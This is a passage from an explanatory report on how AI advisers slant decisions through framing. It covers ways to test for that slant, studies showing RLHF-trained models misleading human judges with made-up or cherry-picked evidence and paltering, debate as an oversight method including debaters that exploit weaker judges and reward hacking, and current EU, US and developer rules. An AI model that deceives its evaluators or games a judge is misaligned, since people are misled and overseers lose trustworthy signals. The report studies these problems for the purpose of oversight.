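7.85 × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² people.

If the lean moves choices from 25% to 75%, about a dozen people in each group are enough to detect it. If it moves them from 45% to 55%, each group needs about 390 people, and a 5-point effect needs almost 1,600 per group. At an hour per person, as in the coin-flip study, the 10-point test would take nearly 800 hours of professional time. A swap test needs no participants, because models can write and grade thousands of answers.

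An outcome test also deliberately steers people, so testers should use invented or past cases and explain the experiment afterwards. A lean that testers add shows how far the system *could* move people, but not how far it already leans, so the two tests are more useful together. In the scanner example, the system recommended Alder 12 percentage points more often than it should have. If hospital staff followed it as closely as the analysts followed their agent, about 0.72 × 12 ≈ 9% of purchases would shift to Alder. This estimate is rough because the tasks differ, but a single hospital would probably never notice such a shift.

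Testers can also use random leans to test whether a framing constraint works. They would give half of the participants memos that follow the constraint and the other half memos that don't, with a random lean in both. If the lean moves decisions by 40 points without the constraint and 35 with it, the constraint reduces the lean's effect only slightly, however fair the memos look.

### What approval training rewards

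The usual way to train a model on people's ratings is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. A second model learns to predict the ratings, and the main model learns to write answers with high predicted ratings. If raters sometimes approve a wrong answer because it sounds good, training will favour answers that sound good.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about a long passage and to write computer programs, without telling them to mislead anyone. For the reading task, the reward came either from earlier evaluators' judgments of similar arguments or from votes on a public website that compares chatbots. For programming, it came from two simple tests that imitated how people check code. The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers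 and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training, with bonuses for judging correctly.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluators' judgments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, public votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

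The models' answers became hardly any more correct. The judges put in at least as much effort, using their full three minutes on reading questions and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model. On the reading task, the trained model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and evidence it had made up or picked selectively from the passage.

Three minutes isn't long enough to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) carefully, so the judges had to rely heavily on the model's argument. People with more time might have done better, but an official with a dozen memos to read is also short of time. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem seems to come from rewarding approval and not from reinforcement learning itself.

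These models were small by current standards, but *Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It estimated how much four misleading habits reduced the benefit users got from an assistant's advice. Before RLHF, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading people with selected true statements, did similar harm. After RLHF, paltering did nearly twice as much harm as before and became the most damaging of the four. Fact-checking each sentence would not catch paltering, because the sentences are true.

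Rewarding correct answers works well for estimates of deaths and false alarms, but it doesn't help with the recommendation in a preference-sensitive decision, because there is no correct answer to reward.

#### Why a rule on one feature may not hold

Approval training also makes it risky to regulate only one feature of the text. Suppose that each extra 10 words about an option makes readers 2 percentage points more likely to choose it, and each extra caveat about its rival adds 4 points. A system that writes 40 extra words and one extra caveat gains 8 + 4 = 12 points. If a rule then requires equal length, the system can still gain 12 points by writing three extra caveats. Training can produce this shift without anyone planning it, because it strengthens whatever still earns approval.

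The numbers are invented, but researchers have seen similar shifts. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues found that the trained model made fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, but its programs were no more likely to work. In *Machine Bullshit*, vague wording became less misleading after RLHF, while paltering became more harmful. Neither experiment tested a framing rule, so the results only suggest how a model might adapt to one.

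Testing several features together makes it harder for a model's lean to move to a feature that isn't measured, and so does keeping some measures out of training. Goldfarb and colleagues publish their standards but not their test prompts, so that developers can't train models to do well on those prompts. They aim to keep about 65% of the prompts from one round to the next and replace the rest. Secret prompts are harder for outsiders to check than Anthropic's public ones, so an auditor might reasonably use some of each. Outcome tests are less vulnerable because a lean that moves to a new feature still affects decisions.

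### A second adviser on the other side

An office could give the official a second AI that argues the opposite, instead of checking one adviser's text. In this method, which researchers call *debate*, two AI systems defend different answers and a judge, usually a person or a weaker AI, decides between them. Researchers hope each side will expose what the other hides. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in one early experiment, many judges went wrong with a single adviser because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

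The COVID-19 experiment had a debate version in which both sides could cite sources. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test on little-known scientific and technological developments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. The table shows how often people were right before and after.

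| Experiment | One adviser | Two opposing advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, science and technology | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate improved accuracy significantly in both experiments. But in the newer experiment, the debate group started well below the other group and had more room to improve. A rough calculation from the percentages suggests that the gap in final accuracy, 57.6% against 48.8%, could be due to chance. The COVID-19 result is firmer, but most of debate's advantage there came from people who already held mainstream views about the disease. Among sceptics, debate's advantage over a single adviser was only 4.7 points, which was not significant.

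Carro and colleagues also combined the votes of several judges after a debate, giving more weight to votes cast with confidence. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest for human judges in the study. Letting the judges discuss the question added nothing. An office that wants a second opinion on a memo might therefore do better to collect written judgments than to hold a meeting.

The comparison with a single adviser is somewhat unfair, because these experiments made that adviser argue for the wrong answer about half the time. A decent AI system would be wrong less often. If people responded to it as they did in the COVID-19 experiment, and it argued for the right answer in a share *a* of cases, they would be right

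83.9*a* + 37.4(1 − *a*) per cent of the time.

That equals the 70.1% from debate when *a* is about 0.70. An adviser that is right more often would leave people better off than debate would, and a less accurate or slanted one would leave them worse off. Debate mainly protects against a bad adviser, so it is most useful when nobody knows how good the adviser is.

#### When debate fails

In earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review, debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. When the debaters had no extra information, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly. Short debates over a long text didn't help either. Debaters can also win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which debate did best of four oversight games between AI systems of unequal strength, but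 success in all four fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI has given mixed results. In the newest experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0% with debate, though that drop could be due to chance. Debate cut the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. When several copies of one model discussed a debate, copies in the minority gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Panels of different models did better.

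Carro and colleagues describe two studies of training with debate. In one, from 2026, debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its developers wanted. In the other, training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

All of these experiments used questions with a right answer, so they can't show whether debate improves a value judgement, such as how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one death. An official could still use debate to hear the best case for each value. But the organisers chose the two answers in advance. If one AI argues for screening everyone and the other for screening no one, neither has much reason to mention screening only people at high risk.

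## What do laws and AI developers require now?

Laws and developers' documents restrict how an AI may influence people, but most leave room for advice that is true but one-sided. The EU bans manipulation only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The US exempts some medical software from device regulation if clinicians can review the reasons for its advice. OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to avoid slanting true information, but their published rules don't include a way to measure slant.

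### The EU ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned manipulative AI since 2 February 2025. The ban applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

- A company puts an AI system on the market, or somebody uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People then decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
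- The decision causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

If a maker of screening equipment has told the AI to favour screening, the screening memo with the 20 per cent figure clearly meets the first condition and comes closer to the second than one might expect. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* describes manipulative techniques as typically exploiting cognitive biases, and a percentage without a baseline arguably does that. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include "misdirection", or drawing attention to some content so that people miss other content. Accuracy isn't a complete defence. The Commission points out that under EU consumer law, even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision.

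On the third condition, the Commission says an informed decision requires knowing the available options and the risks and benefits of each. An official who never sees the death rates lacks some of that knowledge. But the impairment has to be substantial and go beyond "lawful persuasion". According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), lawful persuasion is transparent and respects autonomy. A memo that hides the equipment maker's instruction is not very transparent.

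The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can fall on people other than the decision-maker. The number of people affected also matters, so a national screening programme could cause enough harm to qualify. But funding the programme is defensible in a preference-sensitive decision, so its false alarms and unnecessary treatments could be consequences of a reasonable policy. A regulator would have to argue that the memo led to significant harm even though informed people disagree about which choice is worse. The book experiment fails this condition more clearly, because a less suitable novel does nobody significant harm.

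Honest selective emphasis therefore probably falls outside the ban in most cases. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly, because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban would more likely apply to an AI financial adviser that selected true facts to lead someone into a ruinous investment.

The ban is broader on intent because it can apply even if nobody meant to manipulate anyone, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. One of the Commission's examples is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn approval in training on human feedback. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider took appropriate preventive measures, which gives developers a reason to test for manipulation.

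Consumer law has a lower threshold than the AI Act. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a misleading practice is unlawful if it is likely to change an average consumer's purchasing decision, even if it causes no significant harm. A shopping chatbot that steers people towards sponsored products is therefore more likely to break the directive than the AI Act. But the directive protects only consumers, so it doesn't cover an official reading a policy memo.

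### Oversight and explanations in the EU

The AI Act sets more specific duties for *high-risk* systems, which include AI for certain listed uses, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Under Article 13, providers must give the organisations that use these systems enough information to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, providers must design the systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override them and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 14 mentions this bias particularly for systems that give recommendations.

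These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
| Information and oversight duties for listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
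| The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems put on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act sets out the right to an explanation. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* summarises it as a right to a clear and meaningful account of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that rely on a listed high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Omnibus didn't change the right's starting date but postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so it is doubtful how much anyone can use the right before December 2027.

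The right also belongs to the person affected by the decision, such as someone refused a benefit, and the organisation that made the decision must provide the explanation. A caseworker whom the AI has steered may not be able to explain that influence. In the coin-flip study, most analysts justified their choices with the agent's arguments, and few mentioned the agent.

The screening memo probably wouldn't trigger any of the high-risk duties, because it concerns national policy and doesn't decide anything for an individual. Even where the duties apply, being aware of automation bias may not help much. The book buyers who were warned and saw "Sponsored" labels still chose sponsored books more than half the time.

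Technical standards could eventually make the oversight duty more concrete. According to an October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one of the standards for high-risk AI had appeared, and it covers how providers manage quality. The others were still in development.

### Recommendations to US clinicians

In the US, Congress decided in 2016 that some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria. It must not process or analyse medical images or certain signals, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts. It must work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.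 Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it as a device.

The FDA gives its current interpretation in the guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific answer instead of a list of options counted as a device. The law firm Frier Levitt reports that critics thought this forced developers to invent options where clinical guidelines pointed to a single best one.

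The FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) describes this as a softer stance within the same overall approach. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls the change "a bit confusing" because the guidance still treats software that gives a specific treatment output or directive as failing one of the criteria. A policy of non-enforcement protects developers less than a legal exemption would.

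This is close to a rule about preference-sensitive decisions. If a patient could reasonably choose either surgery or radiation, software that recommends only surgery doesn't benefit from the new policy. If clinical guidelines support only one drug, the software can name that drug without adding an implausible alternative. But the developer makes the first judgment about whether only one option is appropriate, and has an obvious interest in finding only one. The policy may also discourage a useful format, since the sepsis physicians did best with a single recommendation in difficult cases with many possible plans.

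The FDA's approach constrains both framing and explanation. National Law Review's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* (2026) describes the favoured design as software that presents choices instead of giving orders and explains its reasoning well enough for clinicians to assess it. That requirement is sensible, but a clinician can see the reasons and still not use them well, as happened when hospital clinicians saw that a biased model relied on irrelevant features. The criteria also don't address how evenly the software describes the options. It could give survival rates for surgery and death rates for radiation, and still let a clinician review the basis for both.

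### "Unbiased" AI in US government contracts

The US government also requires the language models it buys to follow two principles, set out in President Trump's July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. *Truth-seeking* means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* means that a model is a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". The only dogma the definition names is diversity, equity and inclusion.

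The neutrality principle prohibits developers only from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, so it largely doesn't cover a slant that training produced by accident. It also permits intentional judgments if the user asked for them or can readily find out about them, which means a model with a disclosed slant can comply even if the slant influences people.

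The Office of Management and Budget turned the principles into purchasing guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures. Agencies must put the principles into contracts and ask vendors for documents such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's training, risks and limitations. Users must also have a way to report answers that violate the principles. This approach relies heavily on vendors' documents and on users noticing problems, but users often fail to notice when an answer is slanted.

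For the screening memo, the truth-seeking principle would be more useful than the neutrality principle. It supports including the main uncertainty and could count against a misleading percentage. The neutrality principle wouldn't obviously cover the equipment maker's instruction, because wanting to sell scanners is a commercial motive, not an ideological one.

### What developers ask of their models

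OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The 2025 versions prohibit an assistant from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and they list selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as possible forms of steering. By default, the assistant should also take an objective point of view, describing significant views fairly and giving each one attention in proportion to its support. This rule, like matching expert consensus, works better for questions of fact than for questions of value.

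The phrase "of its own" does not cover an agenda that someone else gives the model, such as an equipment maker's instruction to favour screening. Other parts of the Model Spec limit deception and harm, but an operator can also change the default of objectivity, for example to build a tool that argues for one side.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats the issue mainly as one of honesty. It says Claude should not deliberately create false impressions, including through technically true statements or selective framing, and should not influence people in ways that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their reasoning. As a rough test, if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing somebody, something has probably gone wrong. The hidden instruction to favour screening seems to fail that test.

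On contested questions, Claude should by default give balanced information in neutral terms, but without false balance when the evidence is clear. Operators can turn off this default for purposes such as debate practice, but they can't have Claude manipulate users against their own interests, for example through false urgency. This limit protects users well when their interests are clear. In a preference-sensitive decision, it is harder to show that favouring one option goes against the official's interests, so the rule against creating false impressions probably offers more protection.

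Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, by contrast, focuses on what a model can do. The September 2025 version sets a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if someone could use it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. Reaching the threshold calls for stronger safeguards.

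| Document | What it asks of a recommendation | What operators may change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | No steering towards the model's own agenda; significant views in proportion to their support | The objective default |
| Anthropic's constitution | No false impressions from selective framing; balance on contested questions | The balance, but not the protection against harmful manipulation |
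| Google DeepMind's framework | Nothing specific | Not applicable, since the threshold concerns capability |

A model could stay far below Google DeepMind's threshold and still slant every memo it writes. The other two documents cover slanting, but they describe the companies' aims, and a model may not always meet them.

### How officials use chatbots

Government guidance also matters because the reader of an AI memo may be an official whose chatbot isn't high-risk under the AI Act. AlgorithmWatch examined public registers, official guidance and replies to information requests in Germany, Switzerland and the UK. All three governments have used chatbots for work such as research and summarising documents. The UK's in-house tool, Redbox, had more than 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025. By October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could use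 Microsoft's Copilot Chat for free. The Swiss government has its own tool, GovGPT, and Hamburg and Baden-Württemberg have also developed their own.

Much less is known about what officials ask chatbots. *New Scientist* obtained seven of the prompts that Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had typed into ChatGPT, including a question about why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The British government rejected later, broader requests as "vexatious". Germany's research ministry replied that its minister didn't use chatbots in an official capacity, and the digital ministry had given a similar answer. When AlgorithmWatch's *Summary* appeared, the German chancellery hadn't answered a request pending since January.

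Some official guidance may make slanted answers more likely because it advises officials to give the chatbot context, such as which minister a briefing is for. AlgorithmWatch found that such details could reverse a model's account of the evidence, as in its test with emails from two political offices.

Another of its tests changed only the source of an argument for nuclear power. The model rated the argument's strength at 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to a Swiss university institute and 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which has consistently opposed nuclear power. The model judged the attribution to the foundation implausible. But if the attribution is genuine, an argument that goes against a group's usual position can be stronger evidence, just as advice that goes against an adviser's known lean is. This one example from a small set of tests doesn't show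 how often models make this mistake.

Official safeguards are mostly too vague to catch problems like these. Britain's AI Playbook requires "meaningful human control" and tells officials to review and validate AI outputs. German federal guidelines require traceable results and human oversight. AlgorithmWatch objects that officials learn that they should review an answer but not how to find a bias that fact-checking misses. A Swiss government body goes somewhat further by requiring officials to be able to justify any decision based on generative AI.

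#### Guidelines that cover emphasis

The guidelines by Helming and Marsh apply whenever a chatbot's selection of material, framing or emphasis might influence a decision. This includes influence on what the goal is, whose interests count most, how causes are explained, which options are considered or how a recommendation is justified. Copying data from documents into a table is usually outside the scope, although somebody should still check the figures. Officials who are unsure should assume that the guidelines apply.

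One named person is then responsible for the chatbot's contribution. A second person checks the record, which must show where the chatbot influenced the work, what the official accepted or doubted, and whether the official considered other ways of framing the issue. The guidelines also suggest assessing an argument with and without its source, which might have caught the problem in the nuclear power test.

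Of these texts, the guidelines best cover selective emphasis, but they are voluntary and regulate the office more than the AI. An official could carefully record having considered three framings and still choose the slanted one. A busy official could also write the record afterwards to justify a decision the chatbot had already shaped.

The guidelines depend on training, but the legal duty to provide it is now weaker. AlgorithmWatch had feared that the EU would stop requiring organisations to improve their staff's understanding of AI. The final Omnibus still requires organisations to support that understanding, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

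### From general duties to a test

These duties can become a testable framing constraint only if someone specifies what to measure, on which cases, and how large a difference is acceptable. The Commission's description of an informed decision, which includes the risks and benefits of each option, could easily become a list of required fields. OpenAI's rule against selective emphasis already identifies the behaviour to look for, but two reviewers could disagree about whether a memo breaks it.

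A ministry could write something more precise into a contract:

> The system, running with all of the supplier's instructions, must not recommend either option in more than 55% of 1,000 evenly balanced cases chosen by the ministry. Every memo must give absolute figures for each option's benefits and harms.

The number of cases matters as much as the 55% threshold. A system that has no lean and chooses between balanced options as if by tossing a coin would fail about one time in seven with 200 cases, but only about one time in 700 with 1,000.

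This clause would still miss bias in the caveats, as in the scanner example. The ministry could limit that too, and would have to decide which cases are evenly balanced. These choices involve value judgments, which may be one reason lawmakers prefer words like "significant" and "objective". Broad wording can also cover forms of steering that nobody has thought to measure, whereas a developer can train a model to meet a fixed score. But a ministry can put both a general ban on steering and a few specific tests in the same contract. It doesn't need a new law to do that, since US agencies already impose their own definition of neutrality through contracts.
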